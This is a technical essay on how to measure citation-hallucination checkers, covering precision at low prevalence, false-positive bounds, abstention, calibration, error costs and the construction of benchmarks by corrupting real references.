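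A balanced set can still yield an estimate for a low prevalence if its references are re-weighted. If the set has prevalence p and the target is q, each bad reference gets a weight of q / p and each valid one a weight of (1 − q) / (1 − p). For a target of 2%, the weights in HALLMARK's development set are 0.037 for a bad reference and 2.14 for a valid one, so one valid reference counts as much as 58 bad ones. With these weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a precision of 10.4%, the same as the formula gives. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls this procedure prevalence calibration and notes that it makes every metric the paper analyses independent of class shares. With equal weight on both classes, for example, accuracy becomes balanced accuracy.

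Re-weighting cannot estimate precision if the set has no valid references, and the estimate is unreliable if there are few, because a handful of false positives can change it a lot. Suppose a checker with 90% recall wrongly flags 3 of the 513 valid references in HALLMARK's development set. Its estimated precision at 2% prevalence is 76%. If it had flagged 9, the estimate would be 51%. A balanced set measures recall efficiently, but a set with a larger share of valid references is better for estimating precision at low prevalence.

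Re-weighting can easily correct a benchmark's class balance after the references are collected, but it does not change the mix of references within each class. Getting that mix right is therefore a better reason than class balance to collect references as they occur in real papers.

### Whether the two rates stay the same

All the figures for 2% above assume that recall and the false-positive rate do not change with prevalence. This is true in a narrow sense, because when a checker judges each reference separately, its verdict on one does not depend on how many of the others are bad.

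But each rate is an average over different kinds of reference. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each type of error among the bad references, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the shares of each kind of valid reference, then

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

F = v₁F₁ + v₂F₂ + …

Prevalence appears in neither line, so changing only the number of bad and valid references changes neither rate. Switching to a different set of references usually also changes the share of each type of reference. Among bad references, for instance, realistic but wholly invented ones make up 76 of the 606 in HALLMARK's development set and 40 of the 72 real cases that Kim and colleagues sorted by type.

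The age of the valid references can matter just as much. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of HALLMARK's valid references from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, so its false-positive rate would be about 58% on a list with equal numbers of each. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged about 7% of each group in the same tests. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on the older references four months later, with the same prompt and model name, it flagged 15%, which they attribute to changes in the hosted model. A published false-positive rate can therefore go out of date even if the references stay the same.

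Shi and colleagues ran the same eight checkers on both of their sets, so we can separate the effect of prevalence from that of different references. The "predicted" column below shows the formula's result using each checker's rates from the generated set and the real-world set's prevalence of 14%.

| Checker | Recall, generated → real | False-positive rate, generated → real | Precision, generated | Precision, predicted for real | Precision, measured on real |
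|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72% → 72% | 17% → 47% | 74% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% → 78% | 0% → 48% | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% → 75% | 94% → 26% | 42% | 15% | 32% |
| Shi and colleagues' system | 97% → 95% | 4% → 5% | 95% | 81% | 75% |

For GPTZero, a commercial checker, the lower prevalence accounts for the fall in precision from 74% to 40%, and a higher false-positive rate accounts for the rest of the drop. GPT-5.2 made no false flags among 3,586 valid references in the generated set, so the formula predicts perfect precision at any prevalence. Yet most of its flags on the real-world set were wrong. Its rank by precision fell from first to fifth of the eight checkers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from last to third. A ranking by precision carries over to a new prevalence only if the checkers' detection and false-positive rates stay the same.

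Shi and colleagues point to GPTZero's nearly identical recall on the two sets as evidence that their generated errors resemble real ones. But recall covers only the bad references, and results on the valid ones differed between the sets. The valid references in the generated set come from official bibliographic records, while those in the real-world set come partly from manuscripts, which introduces noise and gaps. This could explain why GPTZero and GPT-5.2 flagged more valid references in the real-world set, but not why Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged fewer.

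The other four models' false-positive rates on the two sets agree to within 0.04 of a percentage point, though two separate samples of about 3,000 references would normally differ by about one point. The two sets of counts are therefore probably not independent, and they should not be taken as evidence that false-positive rates hold steady.

A study outside bibliography gives a cleaner test of the formula. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used a program to detect economic announcements from share-price data and compared its detections with the official calendar. They ran it on three groups of dates, of which 100%, 82% and 10% had a real announcement. Precision was 100%, 91% and 18%, respectively. Averaging the first two results would have predicted about 95% for the third.

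The formula came within 3.3% of the measured value in every group, but Huang and colleagues used each group's own recall, which was 90% in the first group and about two-thirds in the others. With the first group's recall, the prediction for the third would have been 23% instead of 18%. That error matters, but it is much smaller than the error from ignoring prevalence. They also warn that when nearly every item in a test is a true case, precision is close to 100% whatever the false-positive rate is, so the test gives almost no information about that rate.

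A conference can measure the false-positive rate on its own submissions with a modest amount of work. Nearly all the references will be valid, so the conference can run the checker on 1,000 of them and look up by hand only those the checker flags, about 176 for a checker with Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates. Recall is much harder to measure this way, because if 2% of references are bad, the sample would contain only about 20 bad ones.

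## Metrics for a checker that must not flag correct references

The most important metric for a checker that must not flag correct references is its false-positive rate, which means little without the number of valid references tested. A checker that wrongly flags 10% of valid references still has about a one in eight chance of flagging none in a test of 20 valid references.

### How many valid references a test needs

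Suppose a checker flags each valid reference with probability F, independently of the others. The chance that it flags none of n valid references is (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a checker flags none of n valid references, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-flag rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. Zero false flags among 300 valid references therefore supports a rate under 1%. Xu and colleagues' test of 13 models used 50 valid references, so a perfect result there supports only a rate under 6%. HALLMARK's development set has 513, which could support a rate under 0.6% at best.

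A test with 300 valid references can support a claim of "under 1%" only if the checker flags none of them. One false flag raises the number needed to 473, and five raise it to 1,049. A checker that wrongly flags 0.5% of valid references has only a 22% chance of flagging none in a sample of 300, so a test of that size would usually fail to show that its rate is under 1%.

When a checker raises false flags, the report should give an interval around the rate. For example, bibtex-updater flagged 26 of the 513 valid references in HALLMARK's development set, or 5.1%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 7.3%. Kim and colleagues compute their intervals with a bootstrap, which draws 10,000 new samples from the test results and measures how much the score varies between them. The bootstrap fails for a checker with no false flags, because every new sample also has none and the interval has zero width.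 The rule of three still works in that case.

These intervals account only for sampling error among references of the same kind. GPT-5.2's perfect result on Shi and colleagues' generated set gives an upper bound of 0.08%, far below the 48% measured on their real-world set.

### False flags per paper

Authors and conference chairs deal with whole papers, and a false-flag rate that looks low per reference can be high per paper. If a paper has 50 references, all valid, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − F)⁵⁰, where F is the false-flag rate per reference.

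| False-positive rate | Average false flags per paper | Clean papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 16.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory) | 8 | Over 99.9% |

To avoid false flags in 95% of papers whose references are all correct, a checker would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per reference. To show that it meets this rate, it would have to check roughly 2,900 valid references without a false flag, far more than HALLMARK contains.

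Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. The references in one paper tend to share a field, a language and a range of years, and one PDF parser reads them all. Correlation leaves the average number of false flags unchanged but concentrates them in fewer papers. Suppose the rate is 0.2% for nine papers in ten and 8.2% for the tenth, perhaps because databases cover its field poorly. The overall rate is still 1%, but only 18% of clean papers get a false flag, compared with 39% if every paper had the 1% rate. In the poorly covered field, 99% of clean papers get at least one, and the average is four. A benchmark that samples whole papers can measure this directly by reporting the share of clean papers with a false flag, broken down by field and year.

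Correlation also weakens the evidence from a given number of references. If ρ is the correlation between errors on two references in the same paper and each paper supplies m references, then n references are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three hundred references from six papers, with a ρ of only 0.05, are worth about 87. A perfect result on them supports "under 3.5%", not "under 1%". It is therefore better to take a few references from each of many papers.

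A second checker is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Kim and colleagues had twelve language models vote on each reference and flagged it if at least eleven voted against it. Given the models' individual false-positive rates, about three valid references in a million would be flagged if their errors were independent. In fact, 4.7% were. The models often wrongly flag the same references, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

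### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A program that flags nothing has a perfect false-positive rate, so a test also has to report recall. The fairest way to compare checkers is to fix a false-positive rate that users could accept and count how many bad references each checker finds at that rate. If a checker gives each reference a score, testers can raise the threshold for a flag until the false-positive rate is low enough.

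Few of the checkers in Kim and colleagues' comparison can show what they do at 1%, but several happen to operate near 5%:

| Checker | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 4.3% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 5.0% | 48% |
| Vote of twelve models, at least eleven flags | 4.7% | 50% |
| bibtex-updater | 5.1% | 82% |

The vote count can serve as a score with an adjustable threshold. Lowering the threshold from eleven votes to seven raises recall to 78%, but also raises the false-positive rate to 19%. Individual models are harder to adjust because they tend to give the same few confidence values. For seven of the eight models that Kim and colleagues re-scored, the best threshold improved F1 by less than 0.35 percentage points over the default. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained 8 points, but its false-positive rate rose to 34%.

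A threshold also needs to be chosen on data separate from the test set, and a low target for false flags requires many valid references. Khajavi and colleagues chose their two cut-offs on 190 references, of which about 69 would be valid if the sample had the same mix as the whole benchmark. One false flag among 69 is already 1.4%, so a sample of that size is too small to set a 1% limit. They chose the cut-offs to maximize average F1 across the three labels, which gives no special protection to valid references. Their checker stores a score for every reference, so a user with more valid references could choose stricter cut-offs without running the models again.

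### Why tier-weighted F1 rewards over-flagging

Combining the two rates into one score can undo the protection that a separate false-positive rate gives. HALLMARK's tier-weighted F1 is a clear case. It gives a bad reference a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its difficulty, while a false flag always has a weight of 1. If T is the total weight of the bad references that a checker catches, B the total weight of all bad references, and FP the number of false flags,

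tier-weighted F1 = 2T / (T + FP + B).

The development set has 148 easy, 279 medium and 179 hard bad references, so B is 148 + 2 × 279 + 3 × 179 = 1,243. The average bad reference counts about twice as much as a valid one. A program that flags every reference has T = 1,243 and FP = 513, so it scores 2,486 / 2,999, or 0.829.

That is higher than ten of the twelve language models that Kim and colleagues tested on answering from memory. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 0.821 even though it flags 70% of valid references, while GPT-5.4 flags 23% and scores 0.807.

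Kim and colleagues acknowledge that over-flagging can inflate the score and report the Matthews coefficient beside it. They also tested whether other tier weights would change the ranking, but they disclose that a coding error made this check measure weighted recall, which ignores false flags. A simple fix is to give each false flag the average weight of a bad reference, 2.05, so that flagging everything would score 0.70, the same as with ordinary F1. Reporting weighted recall and the false-positive rate as two numbers would be simpler still.

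### Valid references called fabricated

A checker with three labels can make six kinds of mistake, some much more serious than others. If it labels a valid reference as a minor error, the author who cited it has to look at it again, but if it labels the reference as fabricated, it in effect accuses that author of making it up. Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the labels, does not distinguish between these two mistakes.

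Suppose two checkers each judge 100 valid references, 100 with minor errors and 100 fabrications.

| True label | Checker A: valid / minor / fabricated | Checker B: valid / minor / fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 90 / 10 / 0 | 90 / 0 / 10 |
| Minor error | 0 / 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 / 0 |
| Fabricated | 10 / 0 / 90 | 0 / 10 / 90 |

Checkers A and B both have an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 0.90 on every label, so their macro-F1 is also the same. But checker B calls one in ten valid references fabricated, while checker A never does. Only the full table of true and predicted labels shows this difference.

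Li and colleagues publish such a table for their own system and several chatbots. It uses three labels: real, potential (unclear cases such as author nicknames) and hallucinated. The counts in the next table come from their test on BibTeX files, which had 1,023 real and 271 potential references.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Real called hallucinated | Potential called hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own system | 97.1 | 34 (3.3%) | 0 |
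| GPT-5.5 | 75.7 | 60 (5.9%) | 174 (64%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.9 | 24 (2.3%) | 144 (53%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.9 | 26 (2.5%) | 15 (6%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has by far the worst macro-F1, mainly because it passes so many bad references, but it wrongly flags fewer real references than the system with the best macro-F1. That system does better in the last column because it never called a potential reference hallucinated. Someone who regards "Kate" for "Katherine" as correct would also want to count potential references called hallucinated as errors.

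A rise in false flags is also easy to miss in macro-F1. When Li and colleagues' system had to read references from a PDF instead of BibTeX, its macro-F1 fell only from 97.1 to 95.9, but the share of real references it labeled hallucinated doubled to 6.8%.

Their paper also lists a "false-positive rate" that averages 0.3% across the six hallucination codes. For each code, this rate is the share of all other references, including bad ones, that wrongly received that code. The chance that a real reference gets flagged is about ten times as high.

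Without the full table, an F1 score only loosely bounds how often a checker flags valid references as fabricated. Khajavi and colleagues report an F1 of 98.3 for fabrications on 792 test references. If the test set has the same mix of labels as the whole benchmark, at most about nine references were wrongly called fabricated. The error rate among valid references would be about 3% if all nine were valid and zero if all nine had minor errors, so a user who needs a rate below 1% can't tell whether the checker meets that requirement.

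### When a checker abstains

A checker that may answer "cannot tell" needs another column in its table. From the rates that Kim and colleagues publish for bibtex-updater on the development set, one can work out these counts:

| | Passes | Abstains | Flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid references | 438 | 49 | 26 | 513 |
| Bad references | 4 | 105 | 497 | 606 |

The program gave a verdict on 965 of the 1,119 references, a coverage of 86%. Kim and colleagues score the other 154 in three ways:

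| Scoring | Abstentions count as | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Nothing (left out) | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Conservative | Passes | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Aggressive | Flags | 98.7% | 14.0% |

(Turning all 154 abstentions into flags would give 99.3% and 14.6%, so the published aggressive figures seem to leave out a few.)

Which figures to use depends on what users do with an abstention. If nobody checks the unresolved references, they are accepted by default, and the conservative figures apply. If an editor treats "could not verify" as a warning, the aggressive figures are closer to what authors experience. Selective figures cover only the references on which the program did not abstain.

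Kim and colleagues argue that bibtex-updater's low false-positive rate comes from careful matching, not abstention, because the rate barely changes when they exclude abstentions. This shows that the program is fairly reliable when it gives a verdict on this set. It doesn't show that the rate would stay low if the program had to decide every case, and the aggressive rate is nearly three times as high.

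The problem is clearer in their test on biomedical references, where the program flagged 11.2% of 152 valid references and abstained on 71%. If the first figure counts abstentions as passes, as their main results for the program do, it flagged 17 of the 44 references it judged, or 39%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the program mostly loses coverage outside machine learning, but by this count its verdicts on valid references also became much less reliable.

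A score that ignores coverage is easy to game. A checker could judge only the ten easiest references in the development set, five valid and five bad, and abstain on the other 1,109. Its selective recall would be 100% and its selective false-positive rate zero, but its recall would be below 1% under conservative scoring and its false-positive rate 99% under aggressive scoring. Conservative scoring alone can also be gamed, because it never counts an abstention on a valid reference as a false flag.

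A checker can lower its false-positive rate by abstaining even when nobody intends to cheat. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer than its training data. On references from 2024 and 2025, its false-positive rate fell from 76% to zero, but it abstained on 94% of them, leaving about 25 with a verdict. Even if all 25 were valid, zero false positives would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of 11%. The instruction also made the model abstain on 53% of older references, which it should have been able to judge.

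A checker can abstain for reasons other than doubt. All 180 of DeepSeek-R1's "uncertain" verdicts on the 831 references in the public test set were failed calls to the model's server. Its recall is 81% if these are excluded and 64% if they count as passes. In the biomedical test, the provider's safety filter blocked two Claude models from giving verdicts on five valid references on virology and immunology. A test should therefore count technical failures separately and report coverage for valid and bad references, along with both the conservative and the aggressive rates.

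### Confidence scores

A checker can also attach a confidence to each verdict, so that people can look at the doubtful ones first. Its confidences are calibrated if, for example, verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Kim and colleagues sort verdicts into ten bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

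where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. They regard an error below 0.05 as excellent and above 0.2 as unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.041 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.297, although Gemini has much the lower false-positive rate.

A checker's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help sort correct verdicts from wrong ones. A checker that is right 88% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.88 has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for every verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2 is poorly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't separate correct verdicts from wrong ones either. Its median confidence is 0.95 in both cases, and the averages differ by only 0.001.

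Calibration depends on prevalence for the same reason precision does. In HALLMARK's development set, 54% of references are bad. If only 2% are bad at a conference, the odds that a given flag is right are about 0.017 times what they were on the benchmark. A flag with a 0.95 probability of being right on the benchmark has odds of 19 to 1. At the conference, its odds fall to 0.33 to 1, a probability of 25%. Showing reviewers the original 0.95 would badly mislead them.

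A risk–coverage curve shows how well a checker's confidence scores separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. The tester makes the checker abstain on its least confident verdicts first and plots the error rate on the rest as coverage falls. When Kim and colleagues removed the least confident tenth of verdicts, the false-positive rate fell from about 15% to 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from about 16% to 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but stayed at 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gain for the two Claude models is modest, since even at a rate of 10%, a paper with 50 correct references would almost certainly get at least one false flag.

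### When a missed fabrication costs more

One can object that false alarms are the wrong error to focus on. Kim and colleagues themselves write that a fabricated reference that gets published is usually worse than a false alarm, which a reviewer can dismiss.

They say the choice of checker depends on how common bad references are, how much harm a miss does compared with a false flag, and how much time reviewers have. For a conference with few bad references and few reviewers, they recommend a low false-positive rate. They put more weight on recall when authors check their own drafts, when the references are already suspicious, and when a miss would do serious harm or a later human check removes the false flags.

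The first two quantities fit into one formula. If a miss costs k times as much as a false flag, the expected cost per reference, in units of one false flag, is

p(1 − R)k + (1 − p)F,

where p is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. The table applies it to 10,000 references of which 2% are bad, using rates from the development set. The last row is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater available as a tool, from an earlier run of the model.

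| Checker | Misses | False flags | Cost, k = 5 | Cost, k = 50 | Cost, k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 105 | 490 | 1,014 | 5,730 | 52,890 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 1,578 | 1,662 | 2,418 | 9,978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tool | 2 | 4,224 | 4,234 | 4,324 | 5,224 |

If a miss costs five times as much as a false flag, it is slightly cheaper to use no checker at all. At 50 times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone is cheapest, and at 500 times the version with the tool is. A checker with higher recall and more false flags becomes the better choice once k exceeds

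[(1 − p) / p] × (difference in F) / (difference in R).

Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the checker that catches more fabricated references raises about 12 extra false flags for each extra catch when 2% of references are fabricated, but only about 1 when 20% are. This is why an author with a chatbot-written draft should accept many more false flags than a conference should.

The threshold for flagging a single reference also depends on k, the number of times more harmful a miss is than a false flag. If the probability that the reference is bad is π, it is worth flagging when πk > 1 − π, or equivalently when π > 1 / (1 + k). The usual threshold of 0.5 therefore assumes that both errors are equally harmful. The flag whose probability fell to 25% above is worth raising if a miss is more than three times as harmful as a false flag. This rule works only if π is calibrated for the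 real prevalence.

Limited reviewer time can matter more than the cost ratio when choosing a checker. Suppose each flag takes five minutes to check and a conference has 50 hours, enough for 600 flags. Reviewers could check all 585 flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro and would find 95 bad references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would raise 1,761 flags, and a random 600 of them would contain about 62 bad references. Its higher recall would help only if sorting the flags by its confidence scores put more of the bad references in the first 600.

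High recall does not always justify a checker's false flags. Kim and colleagues suggest DeepSeek-V3.2 for cases where a miss is especially harmful. In their latest results, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has slightly higher recall (91.6% against 91.1%) and less than a quarter of the false-positive rate, so it is the better choice however heavily misses are weighted relative to false flags. The suggestion makes more sense with their May results, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 78% of bad references. DeepSeek-V3.2 is cheaper to run, by an estimated $2.75 per thousand references, but checking its extra false flags would cost far more than this saving.

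The argument that a miss is worse also depends on someone checking each flag before acting on it. A false flag then wastes a few minutes. If a conference rejected papers automatically, an honest author could lose a publication to the same flag, and k might fall below 1. Kim and colleagues advise against automatic rejection for this reason. Li and colleagues warn that wrong verdicts can damage authors' reputations, and they also want a person to verify every flag before any editorial decision.

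## Building a labelled set by corrupting real references

To compute any of these metrics, the tester must know the true status of each reference. Naturally occurring fabrications are slow to collect, so most benchmark makers take real references and corrupt some of them. They can label every reference because they know which ones they changed.

Four labelled sets rely mainly on corrupting real references. HALLMARK, by Kim and colleagues, has 2,526 references, and CiteCheck, by Khajavi and colleagues, has 982. Li and colleagues made 2,450 references to test their checker, CiteTracer. CiteAudit, by Shi and colleagues, has 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references, of which 3,586 real and 2,500 fake ones form its generated set. HALLMARK and CiteAudit also include some real-world fabrications.

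| Step | Kim and colleagues | Khajavi and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, generated set | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of real references | Papers from five machine-learning conferences, 2021–2023 | Physics references in 42 topical collections | Open bibliographic repositories | Bibliographic databases, for recent computer science |
| Confirmation | DOI resolves, two databases have the title, authors and venue agree | Each has a working link to a real work | Web search, then at least two of the authors | At least one database has the work |
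| Means of corruption | Fixed rules, GPT-5.1, some by hand | GPT-4o-mini | Several language models | A language model proposes a value, fixed rules limit the change |
| Check on the corrupted item | Database filter, later an audit | A stored description of each change | Search, then human review | Comparison with the original, database search, some human review |
| Split | Development, test, hidden and stress sets | 190 for tuning, 792 for testing | None | None |

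### When databases choose the valid references

Confirming a reference before calling it valid is sensible, but the means of confirmation can distort the test. Suppose a checker flags every reference it cannot find in its databases. Let c be the share of real references that those databases hold, and f the share of these that the checker still flags, perhaps over a misread field. Its false-positive rate on real references is then

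F = (1 − c) + cf.

Suppose a checker's databases cover 90% of real references, and the checker wrongly flags 3% of those and all of the rest. It then wrongly flags 12.7% of real references overall. If the benchmark keeps only references that the same databases confirm, the measured rate falls to 3%, because the benchmark has excluded the real works that the databases lack.

HALLMARK has this problem. Kim and colleagues took records from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, checked their DOIs with Crossref and their titles with Semantic Scholar, and dropped any record that failed a step. Their own checker, bibtex-updater, consults the same three databases. It abstained on 71% of valid references in the biomedical test, which gives some idea of how it performs outside computer science.

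Requiring a title to appear in two databases particularly favours tools that flag a work only when all their databases lack it. Such a tool will seldom flag a work that at least two of its databases hold, so its low false-positive rate is weak evidence of how it performs on real works that none of them covers.

Li and colleagues report where 2,270 of their items came from. Crossref supplied 42% of the original records, DBLP 35%, and the ACL Anthology, a library of computational linguistics papers, 15%. The rest came from three other databases. CiteTracer queries all six, and its store of verified records starts out as a copy of DBLP. Khajavi and colleagues depend less on such databases because they required only that each reference lead to a real work, but 85% of their references lead to arXiv, which their checker can query directly.

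A fairer procedure would sample references from real papers before consulting any database. People could then confirm each one from the publisher's page, a library catalogue or the work itself, and keep it even if no index lists it. Reporting the false-positive rate separately for indexed and unindexed works would show how much a checker depends on index coverage.

### What the valid class leaves out

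All four sets consist mostly of recent research papers. HALLMARK's core is in English and comes from machine learning, apart from 35 recent preprints. A separate set adds 200 valid references from biomedicine and other parts of computer science. Khajavi and colleagues include 40 theses, technical reports, facility documents and databases among their 982 references, too few to estimate a false-positive rate for any of these types. Li and colleagues preferred the most complete records, so their set under-represents the sparse entries common for books and reports. They also left blog posts, code repositories and forum threads out of the synthetic set, reasoning that their checker can send these to a person based on source type alone.

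Such gaps can hide a fault in a checker. Kim and colleagues run some checkers behind a preliminary filter that flags any reference dated before 1900. The filter does no harm on HALLMARK, where no reference dates from before 2021, but it would flag every correct citation of nineteenth-century mathematics. They acknowledge this and advise users working with older literature to relax the rule.

The valid class should also include the harmless variation found in real reference lists. Otherwise, a checker that flags any departure from the database record gets a perfect score on valid references. Li and colleagues do this best. Of their 1,023 valid references, 338 match the record exactly, 342 have changes such as author initials, an abbreviated venue or different capitalization in the title, and 343 shorten the author list to the first author and "et al." The other three teams mostly leave their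 valid references unchanged.

A fair set would also include articles dated by either online or print publication, names with and without accents, titles without their subtitles, and correct citations of both the preprint and the published version. It should have translated titles too, since ICLR's screening flagged some of these.

### Rules for corrupting each field

The table shows the main changes that each team makes.

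| Field | Kim and colleagues | Khajavi and colleagues, minor errors | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Change one or two words, or substitute an invented title | Change at most one or two words | Replace a key term, paraphrase, or invent a title on the same topic | Replace a word, paraphrase, or invent a title on the same topic |
| Authors | Use another paper's authors or placeholder names, or keep only the first and last | Change a name, swap first and last names, add or remove an initial | Add or delete an author, swap given and family names, or invent the whole list | Add or drop an author, or invent the whole list |
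| Venue | Use another real venue or an invented one, or give a preprint a venue | Use a similar journal or publisher | Use a related but wrong venue | Use a plausible but wrong venue |
| Year | Move it five years into the future, or shift a preprint's year | Change it | Shift it to a plausible wrong year | Shift it by one to five years |
| Identifier | Use a DOI that does not resolve, or put a false title and authors beside a real DOI | Change digits or the web domain | Invent one or use another work's | Invent one or use another work's |
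| Pages, volume, publisher | No change | Change publisher location or series details | No change | Invent a value |

Shi and colleagues introduced 1,000 title errors, 1,000 author errors and 500 errors in other fields. Li and colleagues introduced between 166 and 200 errors for each of six fields. In both sets, each corruption changes only one kind of field, so a reference with an invented title still has its real authors, venue and any identifier. Both papers present these items as hallucinated citations, but neither generated set includes a wholly invented reference. Doing well on them would show that a checker can find mismatched fields, not that it can recognise when a work does not exist.

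Kim and colleagues produce wholly invented references in two ways. A program combines random authors, plausible titles and real venues, and GPT-5.1 writes others when asked for a fictional paper from a given venue and range of years.

### One generator at two temperatures

Khajavi and colleagues randomly assigned the references in each topical collection to valid, minor and major groups, so that a checker could not use the topic to guess the label. They then used GPT-4o-mini to corrupt the references in the minor and major groups, with a separate prompt for each group.

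The minor-error prompt requires one to three changes that look like transcription mistakes, with the title kept mostly intact. The fabrication prompt requires a new title that blends terms from two subfields, keeps roughly the original length and structure, and includes an invented proper noun, such as the name of a method. It also requires invented authors, a year three to eight years from the original, and a false identifier.

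The table follows one reference through both. The first two rows are an example from their paper, and the last illustrates what the second prompt asks for.

| Version | Authors | Year | Title | arXiv number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ribeiro | 2019 | Observational Constraints on the Dark Energy Equation of State | 1904.11068 |
| Minor error | Ribeiro, M. | 2020 | Observational Constraints on the Dark Energy Equation of State | 1904.11069 |
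| Fabrication | Dresk & Alvarrin | 2013 | Interferometric Bounds on the Viscosity Tensor with the VelmarGrid Method | 1306.9914 |

Only one of the three changes in the second row, the new arXiv number, is clearly an error. An added initial is harmless, and a 2019 preprint could easily appear in a journal in 2020. The prompt lists added initials among its suggested changes and allows just one change per reference. A model that followed it could therefore add only an initial and produce a correct reference labelled as a minor error.

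Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Khajavi and colleagues set it to 0.7 for minor errors, to keep the edits conservative, and to 0.9 for fabrications, to encourage larger changes. They used the same model for both so that a checker could not tell the two classes apart by recognising which model wrote them.

This addresses only half of the problem. The valid references never pass through GPT-4o-mini, so any pattern the model introduces can distinguish the corrupted references from the valid ones. In both minor errors shown in the paper, for example, the corrupted version adds an initial where the original has only a surname. Two examples are weak evidence, but the risk is easy to reduce by having the same model rewrite the valid references too, with instructions to make only harmless changes.

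### Wrong labels

A model asked to invent a paper sometimes reproduces a real one. Kim and colleagues checked GPT-5.1's invented papers against Crossref and DBLP and removed about 12% as too similar to real papers.

The filter missed many more. A later audit rechecked the references in live databases and found that 27 of the 633 supposedly bad references in the development set were real papers. GPT-5.1 or another model had written 23 of them, about one in five of the 113 model-written references in the set at the time, all of which had passed the filter. The other four came from rule-based changes, which can also produce a real reference by accident, for instance if a preprint is assigned a venue that later publishes it.

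Before the correction, a perfect checker would have scored a recall of only 95.7%, because it would have passed those 27 references. The wrong labels also counted false positives as correct detections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19 of the 27 real papers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 8, so Sonnet would have received credit for 11 more of these false positives than Opus.

The 27 papers also provide a small test of the selection problem, because they are in the valid class but did not come from DBLP. The rates in the last column are calculated from the published totals.

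| Model | Flagged among the 27 relabelled papers | Flagged among the other 486 valid references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | about 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | about 15% |

All three models flagged the relabelled papers more often. The sample is small, and some of these references may still contain minor errors that justified a flag. But we would expect a difference in this direction if clean database records are unusually easy to accept.

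The audit could correct a label only if a live database listed the work. If a reference labelled as fabricated described a real report that the databases didn't index, it would keep its wrong label, and a checker that relies on the same databases would get credit for flagging it.

Preparing data can also damage valid references. When Kim and colleagues converted the ChatGPT citations from Walters and Wilder's study, a parsing bug dropped the last author from some entries. Their program then flagged valid references that the conversion had made wrong. They found the bug by examining each false positive and each miss, then rescored the set.

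Khajavi and colleagues label a reference valid if GPT-4o-mini fails to corrupt it after repeated attempts. This rule is sound, since the reference stays unchanged. The greater risk is that the original is already wrong. Their paper prints one original, by Bean and Melchiorri, with the year 2009 and the arXiv number astro-ph/0110472. The first four digits give the year and month of submission, October 2001. An eight-year gap is hard to explain as a publication delay, and they tell chatbots to classify a reference as a major error if its year is off by five or more. This original was turned into a fabrication, so its year did not make the label wrong, but the 356 valid references come from the same pool and could contain similar errors.

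In another example, the corruption changed a paper's year from 2009 to 2008, but its arXiv number dates from April 2008. For a checker that compared the reference with the preprint record, the "error" had corrected the year, although the link was still wrong.

The other two teams put more work into checking labels. Shi and colleagues kept a fake only if they could find no authoritative record that matched it. At least two of them reviewed each reference independently, and they excluded any they could not agree on. Excluding these references makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, because references that reviewers disagree on are probably also hard for checkers.

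Li and colleagues kept 2,450 of 3,100 items after three checks. They used a program to compare each corrupted reference with its original and confirm that only the intended field had changed. They also confirmed that the valid references matched database records exactly, and checked by hand that every nickname was a recognised form of the author's name.

### Features that give away the label

A benchmark with correct labels can still be too easy if corruption leaves visible traces. Kim and colleagues looked for such traces by training a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on eight surface features of the entries in the development set: whether the entry had a DOI, the number of fields, the number of authors, the length of the title in characters and in words, the year, the entry type, and whether it named a proceedings volume. They did not give the classifier the titles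 or names themselves.

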